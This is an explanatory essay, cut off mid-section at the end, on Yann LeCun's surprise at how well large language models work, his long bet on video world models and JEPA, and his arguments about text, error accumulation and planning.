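# Yann LeCun's surprise at how well large language models work

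## What LeCun expected before language models succeeded

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the network's parameters) until the network produces the right outputs. LeCun is best known for the convolutional network, a design for recognising images in which each unit takes its input from one small patch of the picture. Banks were using cheque-reading machines built on it by the mid-1990s, as he recounted in *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta, until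 the end of 2025. He is a professor at New York University and chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well large language models worked. He then denied that bigger ones would reach human intelligence. How much his surprise should count depends on what he had expected and what he had told the public such models could not do.

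### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.3 to "mat" and 0.1 to "floor". The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so the error is about 1.2 when *p* is 0.3 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. To write, the model picks a token from its vocabulary, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems.

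Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. It is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a system to predict hidden or future parts of its data. Google's language model BERT also learned this way, by filling in the roughly 15% of words that its trainers had removed from a passage. LeCun was promoting self-supervised learning well before LLMs became famous. He and his colleague Ishan Misra explained in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that most successful systems had learned from hand-labelled examples, and that people cannot label everything in the world.

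A world model, in LeCun's sense, is a component that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. One of his examples is a learner driver on a road beside a cliff. She has never driven over the edge, but she can predict without trying it that turning the wheel will send the car off the road and make it fall.

With a world model a system can do what LeCun calls planning: it searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach a goal. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* an action and *f* the world model, the model predicts each new state from the last one:

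*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

The planner proposes a series of arm movements, runs them through *f*, and gives the predicted outcome a score that is low if the hand ends up holding the cup and higher for every collision on the way. It changes the movements until the score stops falling. Then the robot makes the first movement and the planner starts again. LeCun does not claim this method is new. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s with models they mostly wrote by hand, whereas he wants machines to learn the model.

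His design for that is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Two encoder networks turn a stretch of video *x* and the stretch that follows it, *y*, into abstract representations, and a third network learns to predict the representation of *y* from that of *x*. The system never has to reproduce the pixels of *y*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrates the benefit with a driver, who may need to anticipate the other cars but doesn't need to know the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. A good representation therefore includes the cars and omits the leaves. A known problem with the design is "collapse", in which the encoders give the same output for every input, making prediction perfect but useless. Training therefore has to make the representations as informative about the video as possible while keeping them predictable.

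### The bet on video

In *Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of lecture slides that seem to date from 2006, LeCun described intelligence as "modeling, prediction, and evaluation" and held that the more intelligent an organism is, the better it predicts the world and the results of its own actions. The slides start from the senses. LeCun noted that most of the brain activity of higher animals goes to perception, and most of the rest to controlling movement. Someone who starts there will naturally look to video for training data.

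LeCun described this expectation much later, in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). The idea was to train a system to predict what happens next in a video. To do that well, the system would have to learn how the world works, including that space has three dimensions, that objects move independently, and that a rolling ball is easier to predict than a dog. LeCun said he concentrated on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything." Lex Fridman, introducing Misra in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ishan Misra*, described the ambition as leaving a robot to watch YouTube all night and finding a much smarter robot in the morning.

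Video proved harder to predict. Suppose the last frame shows a man facing the camera, who may turn his head left or right. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible futures, which in this case is a blur. LeCun used himself as the example when he explained this to Fridman in 2019, and added that nobody can plan with blurry predictions.

His main position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), cites some of his earlier work on prediction with co-workers. In 2015, he, Michael Mathieu and Camille Couprie sharpened the predicted frames by adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell predicted frames from real ones. In 2017, he and others predicted a map of the scene instead of pixels, with each region marked as road, car, person and so on. This avoided the blur but relied on a vision system trained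 on labelled images, so it brought back the human labelling that self-supervised learning was supposed to remove. A 2019 paper with Mikael Henaff and Alfredo Canziani applied prediction to driving in dense traffic. JEPA continues this work, but the system learns for itself what to keep and what to leave out.

LeCun told Manyika that he had been working on video prediction for "at least ten years" before prediction succeeded on text. The figure is hard to check. The bibliography lists a 2010 paper of his on visual features that stay stable over time, which may count as a beginning, but its papers on predicting actual video frames start in 2015. In the 2019 interview he said he had been advocating predictive world models for "like five years". By any of these dates, the programme was well under way before OpenAI unveiled its LLM GPT-3 in June 2020.

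In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said he had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language processing, and he found it surprising that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text." Neither remark means that he had expected text prediction to fail. He seems not to have had much of a forecast about it, and he said he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing, though he thought it useful. He also recalled early hints, such as Google's Word2vec and Meta's fastText, which used a shallow kind of self-supervised learning to turn words into lists of numbers. He said all this after the event, so his memory may have simplified what he thought at the time.

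The 2019 interview is better evidence because it came before GPT-3. LeCun told Fridman that the most successful language systems all used self-supervised learning, but that the method did not yet work well on images and video. He explained that a network can assign a probability to each of 100,000 words, but no one knew how to represent all the pictures that might come next. He said the language systems understood text "to some level", but that human-level intelligence would need language grounded in reality.

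LeCun kept the same order of work even though text had taken the lead. Fridman asked what it would take to build the talking assistant in the film *Her*, which both men treated as far out of reach. LeCun compared the task to crossing a mountain range in which only the nearest peak is visible, with perhaps fifty more behind it. The nearest peak was getting machines to learn models of the world by observation, as babies do. He thus thought this problem had to be solved before anyone could build a convincing conversational assistant, and he did not mention text prediction as an alternative. Of everything he said before ChatGPT, this probably comes closest to an expectation that later chatbots contradicted, although the assistant in the film does much more than chat.

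### What he said text models could not do

LeCun's first widely reported assessment of an LLM was a Facebook post on 27 October 2020, four months after GPT-3's release. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he wrote that the model was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a dialogue, and that other approaches did better. He called it "entertaining, and perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". He also wrote that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models, according to Futurism.

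In the same post, LeCun also criticised the whole approach behind GPT-3. He likened the hope of getting intelligent machines from ever larger language models to an attempt at a moon flight in a high-altitude aeroplane. "You might beat altitude records", he said, but reaching the moon needs a completely different approach. His reason, quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, was that GPT-3 had no knowledge of how the world works. In his view, it only appeared to have some, picked up from the statistics of text, and that knowledge was "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality".

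As support, LeCun cited a trial by Nabla, a medical technology firm co-founded by two of his former Facebook colleagues. Nabla's researchers tried GPT-3 on a range of healthcare tasks and found it helpful for locating information in long documents and for simple bookings. But it lost track of a patient's request for an appointment before 6 p.m., made basic errors of diagnosis, and in one mental-health exchange recommended suicide. The trial is good evidence that GPT-3 was unfit for clinical use, and OpenAI's own guidelines classed healthcare as high-stakes and diagnosis as an unsupported use. It is weak evidence for LeCun's broader claim, because a model can fail at medicine by being small or badly trained, and the trial could not separate those causes from a limit on text prediction itself. LeCun's comparison also leaves room for LLMs to keep improving at what they already do, just as an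 airplane can set altitude records without being able to reach the moon.

The position paper followed on 27 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of it sets out LeCun's design for an intelligent agent, with only a page or so on LLMs near the end. His tone had changed, and he was already describing LLMs in terms of surprise. He wrote that they had been "astonishingly successful at capturing knowledge present in text" and that they seemed to possess a "surprisingly large amount of background knowledge".

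He still did not believe that scaling up these models would be enough for human-level AI, and he gave two main reasons. The models handle everything as tokens, which suits text but not video. They are also capable of only "very limited forms of reasoning", because they have no means of searching for the best course of action, and giving one a new goal as it runs was "essentially impossible". He added that much of common sense appears in no text and comes from dealing with the physical world, a point he had also made in January 2022, on his second visit to the Lex Fridman Podcast, with an example about an object on a pushed table. He had come to think that the models knew more, but he still wrote that the common-sense knowledge of LLMs is "very shallow and can be disconnected from reality". This is nearly the same sentence as in his Facebook post, with "can be" added.

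LeCun made the fullest statement of the case in *AI and the limits of language*, an essay he wrote with Jacob Browning, a postdoctoral researcher at New York University who works on the philosophy of AI. *Noema* magazine published it on 23 August 2022, after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA to be a person. Browning and LeCun give LLMs more credit than the essay's reputation suggests. They argue that any question has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that must keep predicting the right one has to acquire real skills, such as explaining jokes, solving word problems and working out logic puzzles. They call the result "some genuine understanding".

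They also call it shallow, and their argument is more about language than about neural networks. Language compresses information, so it is good at stating how distinct objects relate to one another but poor at conveying an irregular shape, the workings of a complicated mechanism or the movements needed to surf a wave. Reading a score differs from hearing the music, and both differ from being able to play it. People can communicate in words because they share an understanding of the world that they did not get from words, and they use it to fill in what a sentence omits. A machine that has only the sentences lacks that understanding. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, even if its training runs "until the heat death of the universe", a line that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer quoted in *The debate over understanding in AI's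 large language models* (2023).

Browning and LeCun describe two kinds of limits in the essay. They report that LLMs can explain long division without being able to do it, and that they have the attention span and memory of "roughly a paragraph". These are observations about the systems of 2022, and engineers could hope to fix both faults without affecting the main argument. The heat-death sentence is a broader claim about any possible system trained on language *alone*, however long it is trained. It doesn't cover networks that also learn from images or video, a deliberate exclusion given what LeCun was trying to build.

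Even so, he was not hostile to language models as tools. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Critics soon showed that it produced fluent nonsense. LeCun had advertised it on Twitter on the day of its release, and he "defended Galactica to the end", according to a *Technology Review* article quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022).

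## What he said surprised him, and how he explains it

LeCun admitted his surprise most plainly in a 2023 interview with TIME, which asked him to compare the excitement over AI with earlier cycles of hype. He replied that this time the public had something to play with, and that researchers, himself among them, "have been surprised by how well LLMs have worked". He immediately added that the models were far from perfect, and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not produce human intelligence. He called LLMs interesting but "actually an off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines.

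Here LeCun concedes that the models perform well in general, but he names no particular ability. In the same interview he said that Geoffrey Hinton "believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are", and that Hinton had therefore begun to worry about superintelligent machines. LeCun had watched the same systems improve without changing his mind about where they were heading.

LeCun had already used the highway image in a Twitter thread in early February 2023, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. He was more exact there than in the interview about what he rejects, which is a system that only predicts one word after another and in his view can neither plan nor reason. But he called transformers (the network design behind LLMs) trained with self-supervision "clearly a component of the solution", within a larger system that can also plan and learn models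 of reality. He added that LLMs as they stood were useful and fun.

TIME interviewed him again on 26 January 2024 and asked whether more computing power and data would turn LLMs into artificial general intelligence. "It's astonishing how [LLMs] work, if you train them at scale," he said, but he called them very limited, saying that they made things up, did not really understand the real world, and could plan only things they had been trained on. He later argued that openly released models were not dangerous, because current systems "can't invent new things" and would more or less regurgitate their training data.

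Two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman told LeCun that his objections made sense, but that anyone who had applied them three years earlier would have failed to predict the success of LLMs. He asked whether it made sense to LeCun that they were "so damn good". LeCun said yes, and called LLMs an "incredibly impressive demonstration" that self-supervised learning works. He listed what it had made possible, including translation among hundreds of languages, summaries and question answering.

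LeCun mentioned a surprise only after that, and he didn't say whose it was. He said "There was a surprise many years ago" with models that produce each word from the previous ones alone. When developers make these models very big and train them on lots of data, he said, "they tend to really understand more about language". Fridman asked whether he meant GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, and LeCun agreed that the surprise came around then.

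The 2019 date is hard to reconcile with his later criticism of GPT-3. More than a year after GPT-2 came out, he wrote on Facebook that GPT-3, its much larger successor, was "not very good" at answering questions. He may have been surprised in 2019 and still been critical of GPT-3, or he may have been describing the field's reaction, with his own surprise coming later. The transcript supports either reading.

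Fridman pressed him again, asking how systems without a deep understanding of the world could be so convincing. "We're fooled by their fluency," LeCun replied. He had made the same point in a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, where he said that people wrongly assume anything fluent is intelligent. This explains why users might overrate a chatbot, but not why the chatbot can translate. It also doesn't answer the harder part of Fridman's question, which was why someone with LeCun's objections should have expected language models to succeed.

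In 2025 LeCun emphasized that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes him telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that May, "This is just not going to happen." In July he acknowledged that LLMs were useful tools but defended calling them a "dead end", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

LeCun made his most specific statement in early 2026, when James Manyika asked what had surprised him about the past decade of AI. He first mentioned how quickly companies had adopted neural networks for speech recognition, within eighteen months of the first papers. His surprise about language, as LeCun and Manyika record it, was that prediction, his favoured method, worked so well on text in such a simple form, when he had been trying to make it work on video. He does not say in any of these statements that he had been wrong.

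### Surprise at a familiar recipe

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, LeCun did not sound surprised. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," he told a small online gathering of reporters and executives, and he called it "nothing revolutionary," ZDNet reported. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* had asked whether the public would ever credit Meta's AI laboratory with breakthroughs as it credited OpenAI.

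LeCun responded that ChatGPT relied on techniques developed outside OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer, Yoshua Bengio had built the first neural language model some twenty years earlier, and DeepMind had pioneered the technique of improving a model with human rankings of its output. LeCun himself had advocated self-supervised learning since before OpenAI existed. He saw OpenAI's contribution as good engineering, and compared ChatGPT to the self-driving vehicle that won a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He called ChatGPT "well put together" and said half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology.

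As Meta's AI chief, LeCun had an interest in playing down ChatGPT. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, pointed out that Meta's own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, had received a lot of bad press the previous summer, and that the company had taken down its Galactica demonstration after three days. Carpenter also reported that AI researchers generally agreed with the substance of what LeCun said. LeCun tweeted that he was not criticising OpenAI's work, only trying to correct a public "perception" that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else.

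The remark and the later surprise are compatible, because the remark was about who invented the techniques and the surprise was about how well the system works. But if the techniques were old, most of what was new in the result came from size, data and careful engineering. In his own account of the GPT-2 period, LeCun was surprised by what happened "when you scale them up". That gives him some reason to be less confident in his next forecast about scaling. To defend that forecast, he has to argue that scaling improved the models at language but will never supply the parts he thinks they lack.

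He could also count the success of LLMs as his own, as a vindication of the training method he had promoted, though on a kind of data that had not much interested him. In the 2023 TIME interview, he said that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook had been at about 25% five years earlier, and that automatic systems accounted for 95% of the hate speech taken down the previous year. He attributed the progress entirely to large pretrained transformers.

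### Why text was the easy case

LeCun's main explanation for the success is the one he had sketched for Fridman in 2019, that text consists of discrete tokens. Take a vocabulary of 100,000. After reading the previous tokens, the network gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*(*i*), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(next token = *i* | previous tokens) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / [exp(*z*(1)) + exp(*z*(2)) + … + exp(*z*(100,000))]

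The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A computer can easily calculate the sum for 100,000 tokens. The next word can't be predicted with certainty, and it doesn't have to be, because the model can represent the uncertainty exactly by giving each token a probability.

There is no such list for video frames. A small picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has about 10^473,000 possible forms. Giving each one a probability in the same way would need a denominator with that many terms. LeCun told Manyika that the problem is mathematically intractable and that physicists have struggled with it for decades.

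The counting argument alone is too strong, because it applies to text as well. A text of 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible versions, and an LLM handles them by predicting one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities. Engineers have tried to treat pictures the same way. In the approach LeCun describes as "let's just tokenize the world," they cut each frame into little squares, turn every square into a list of numbers like the one that represents a word, and have a gigantic model predict the next few frames. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he said.

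LeCun's explanation is mainly that language leaves out unpredictable detail. In the 2024 podcast he imagined a camera panning around the room where he and Fridman were sitting. A system might predict that a wall and a light will come into view, but it can't work out from what it has seen so far what the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet will look like. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details. Language, which LeCun called "already to some level abstract", largely avoids this problem because a person describing the room has already left them out.

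An obvious objection is that image and video generators already produce convincing pictures, including pictures of carpets. Many of them are diffusion models, which LeCun explained to Manyika. During training, a program adds noise to a real image step by step, and the network learns how to change the image at each step to make it slightly less noisy. To generate a picture, the system starts with noise and repeatedly makes these changes until the result looks like the training data.

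This procedure never needs the impossible sum. The probability of a frame *y* can be written as exp(−*E*(*y*)) / *Z*, where *E* is a score that is low for realistic frames and *Z* is the sum over all frames, so log *p*(*y*) = −*E*(*y*) − log *Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every frame, it drops out when the network estimates only which small change would make this frame more probable. A diffusion model can therefore produce plausible frames without being able to compute how probable any of them is, so video can be generated even though nobody can compute the full distribution.

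LeCun answers that generating frames is different from understanding them. The evidence he gave Fridman comes from a decade of attempts at Meta. Researchers removed patches from images, trained a network to restore them, and then used its features for a separate task such as recognising objects. The same network did much better when it was trained on labelled images instead. LeCun called the attempts to learn good features by reconstruction "a complete failure". V-JEPA, the video version of his own architecture, hides one region of the picture across 16 frames and predicts only an abstract representation of that region. A classifier using its features could name the action in a video with "pretty good accuracy", and preliminary results suggested that the features could also help to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

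These results support his choice of method for learning to recognise things, but they are weaker evidence about video generators, because a network can have poor features for sorting photographs and still have learned something about how objects fall. The comparison is also his own summary of work that his laboratory had a stake in.

The argument from tokens also doesn't account for the effect of scale. It explains why text was easier than video, but Bengio's small model of twenty years earlier also chose from a finite vocabulary, and it couldn't hold a conversation. People were surprised by how much a network learned when the same task was made far larger, and the size of the vocabulary doesn't explain that. The success on text ought to have surprised LeCun even more, given his claim to Fridman that self-supervised learning should learn less from text than from video because text is less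 redundant and so has less structure for the network to discover.

### Code and mathematics

During 2026 LeCun extended his praise beyond ordinary language. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding but were "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Gamble, who spoke with LeCun, reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun believes in language models for two domains, coding and mathematics. In posts that July, LeCun excluded human language, computer languages and mathematics from the kinds of data he thinks generative models cannot handle.

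He said much the same at a panel on industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reported him saying that AI could prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he explained that next-word prediction excels where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics, but that most real-world information is far less predictable. He said that getting machines to understand language "turns out to be easy", but that getting them to understand the physical world is much harder.

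LeCun's largest concession appears in a Korean report of the same event, Park Ji-eun's *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (2026). Park quotes him, in translation, as saying that current AI merely replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In January 2024 he had told TIME, without exceptions, that the systems could not invent new things. The Korean wording implies that AI can now invent new things in those two fields. That goes further than calling the models useful, though it rests on a single translated sentence from an answer meant to calm fears about AI escaping human control.

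Predictability alone explains this exception poorly. The argument from tokens covers code and proofs, since both consist of symbols from a finite set, but the next line of a proof that nobody has yet found is hardly predictable from earlier texts. LeCun gave Manyika a better reason in passing when he said that if a model's outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them". A developer can have the model produce many attempts, test each one automatically, and train it to favour those that pass, without needing a person to grade them. He also said that systems which search through many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", so he can admire their results without crediting next-token prediction.

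LeCun had drawn the same contrast before Seoul. In the 2024 podcast he cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and integrals are easy for computers, but things people do without thinking are hard. His examples then were LLMs that could pass the bar exam and machines that could not load a dishwasher. By October 2026 he also counted theorem-proving as easy for computers, but he had not said so in advance. If each new success counts as easy once it has happened, no success in language, code or mathematics can count as evidence against his view. His view can still be tested on the physical side of the contrast, where he named household robots and cars that drive themselves everywhere without human help.

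## His reasons for denying understanding and planning

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun named four abilities that an intelligent system needs: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs can do none of these, or can do them only "in a very primitive way". He argued this partly because he thinks text carries too little information for a system to learn about the world from it, and partly because of how an LLM produces an answer.

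### How much a child sees

LeCun compares the text that an LLM learns from with what a small child sees. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reported his latest figures, taken from an interview clip, in *Yann LeCun: Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

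Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

He rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

In 2024 he had drawn the same conclusion from very different numbers. He gave Fridman a figure of 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to finish. He estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, which gives the child about 1,150 terabytes. The child's total was then nearly sixty times that of the text and is now less than twice as large, mostly because LeCun cut his estimate for the optic nerve to a tenth. If his conclusion holds in both cases, it can't depend on the ratio. With the totals now roughly equal, his argument has to be that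 sight carries a different kind of information from text, and the calculation doesn't show that.

Fridman objected that bytes are a poor measure, because language is compressed and a sentence may hold far more knowledge than the same number of bytes of video. LeCun eventually agreed, saying "You're right about that", but still argued that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, which text has less of than video. Two successive frames of a film are almost identical, so the second adds little information, but the overlap allows a system to predict one from the other and discover that objects persist and move.

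This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the byte count as a measure of how much there is to learn. Redundancy alone is no better a measure, since a learner gets nothing from either a file of random digits, which has no redundancy, or a film of a blank wall, which is almost entirely redundant. The relevant measure is how much useful structure a learner can extract, and the record so far favours text, where self-supervised learning succeeded first.

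Children born blind are also a problem for LeCun's calculation, since they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence. LeCun could point to touch, which he told Fridman has a similar bandwidth to vision. That would defend the claim that people need some contact with the world, but it would make the figure for the eye less important. He doesn't insist that the contact be physical, and says a simulated world might be enough.

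Fridman also suggested that text contains common sense implicitly. For example, people joke about dropped cups, and a system could infer from enough of these jokes that cups fall and break. LeCun repeated his view that most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text". Neither man offered a measurement. They disagreed about what a text-trained network contains, which researchers can examine.

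The argument also covers only systems trained on text alone, and many current models learn from images too. In 2024 LeCun separately criticized how developers add vision to LLMs. They train a vision system, convert its output into something resembling tokens and feed that to the LLM. He called this a hack that uses language as a crutch for poor vision. He expected combining vision and language to succeed eventually, but wanted machines to learn how the world works first.

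### Errors that multiply

LeCun's slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023 included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The reasoning is that each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is *e* for every token, whatever came before, and no later token can repair the damage, then

*P*(an answer of *n* tokens is still right) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

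With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the probability is about 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is below 1%.

LeCun told Fridman that treating the errors as independent is "a very strong assumption", but he still concluded that the risk of nonsense grows exponentially with length. The assumption greatly affects how many answers contain errors. If 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain 1,000 errors in total, and the errors fall at random, about 37% of the answers have none. If the errors come in bunches of ten, because a model that has misread a question gets many words wrong in a row, about 90% of the answers have none, even though the error rate per token is the same.

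Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from LeCun's assumptions and turned the formula round. They asked how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to some level *s*. If *p* is the chance of getting one step right, the answer is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the task can be about 690 steps long, and at 99.99% about 6,900. So the formula that seemed to rule out long answers also implies that each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times longer. The chance of success falls exponentially with length at any fixed error rate, but developers keep lowering that rate.

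Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so any errors came from carrying out the plan. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best openly available model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

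To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers to the history. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text apparently continues a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this. These errors made later errors more likely, which contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent but fits his pessimism about recovery.

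The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps, and each step can take several tokens. At one error in 1,000, it would have completed all 2,176 steps correctly only 11% of the time.

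Adding numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues call success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also cite measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. Under the formula, the same doubling would occur if the error rate per step halved every seven months. Errors can still accumulate, but these results show that they don't impose the fixed limit on length that "doomed" implied.

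LeCun has a better argument about errors that doesn't need the formula. When Fridman suggested that training might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions form a "long tail" too large to cover. He gave the example of a question that a model answers perfectly in English but gets completely wrong once someone translates a few of the words into another language. In the 2026 conversation he published with Manyika, he repeated the point, saying that a system that had seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look "totally stupid". This argument predicts failures on unfamiliar questions even when the answer is short, and the prediction can still be tested as models change.

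### Search and the "pure" LLM

LeCun also objects to how an LLM arrives at an answer. For each token, the network runs the text through a fixed number of layers, so the total computation depends on how many tokens it writes, not on how hard the question is. People spend longer on harder problems, which is why he told Fridman that the reasoning in LLMs is "very, very primitive".

He would replace it with a search for an answer that meets a goal. Suppose a trained network gives a score *E*(*x*, *z*) that is near zero when *z* represents a good answer to question *x*, and larger when it represents a bad one. The system starts with a rough *z* and improves it repeatedly:

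*z*(new) = *z*(old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*z*

The derivative gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it, set by *η*, lowers the score. Once the score stops falling, a decoder turns *z* into words. He proposes the same method for planning a robot's movements, except that there it optimizes the movements instead of an answer.

An LLM can get around the fixed computation per token by writing more tokens. Sinha and colleagues found that the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, when told to answer directly, could not handle more than six numbers in a turn. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, handled over 100. R1 uses the same computation per token as V3, but it could write many more tokens before answering.

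Other systems do search in LeCun's sense. An LLM generates many candidate answers, and a second network rates them and picks the best. If each attempt has probability *q* of being right, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 1% and 300 attempts, that is 95%. More attempts help here, provided that the second network can recognise a right answer.

LeCun grants that this is search, but he told Fridman that it is "horribly inefficient", because the LLM has to run in full for every candidate, whereas a derivative gives the direction in which to improve the current one. This is a serious engineering objection to the method's efficiency, but an inefficient method can still reach the answer, and computing gets cheaper.

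His other response is to deny that such systems are pure LLMs. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in LeCun and Manyika. The distinction has a sound technical basis. He and Manyika compare such systems with programs for chess and Go. In those programs, one component proposes moves and another evaluates positions, and nobody would credit the whole result to the first. But the distinction makes the claim that a pure LLM cannot search true by definition. If a system built around an LLM plans well, LeCun can credit the added parts, so no result from such a system could show that he is wrong about LLMs.

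The definition also fits poorly with how he speaks in public. In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered LLMs a dead end. Readers of that headline would naturally assume he meant the product they use, but the models behind such products may not be pure LLMs in his sense.

In 2024 he made a testable forecast, telling Fridman that many dialogue systems would gain the ability to plan their answers over the next few years, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different from" autoregressive LLMs. The first half has held up better than the second. Thinking models such as R1 still write their reasoning one token at a time, and differ from earlier LLMs mainly in how developers train them. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, having a model make several attempts and vote on the answer helped only marginally, while a single long chain of reasoning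 helped greatly. LeCun's distinction fits that case poorly, because no second network picks the answer, yet the model solves problems that it couldn't solve by answering at once. He could say that reinforcement learning did the searching in advance, but then he would have to say how much of that training makes a model no longer an LLM.

His case is stronger for physical action. To travel from his New York office to Paris, he has to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from his chair, and so on down to controlling single muscles. He conceded to Fridman that an LLM can produce the upper levels of such a plan if its training included similar plans, and that most people also learn those plans from others. Below a certain level, words no longer describe the movements, so a model of text has no data to learn them from. But LeCun also said that nobody yet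 knows how to train a system to learn the levels that such a plan requires. His own architecture was therefore still a proposal on this point.

### What the October 2026 paper measured

Experiments can help show whether a network trained on text has picked up the structure of the visible world. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Randall Balestriero of Brown University and LeCun tested an idea that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group had noticed that the internal representations of vision models and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that both are converging on a shared picture of reality.

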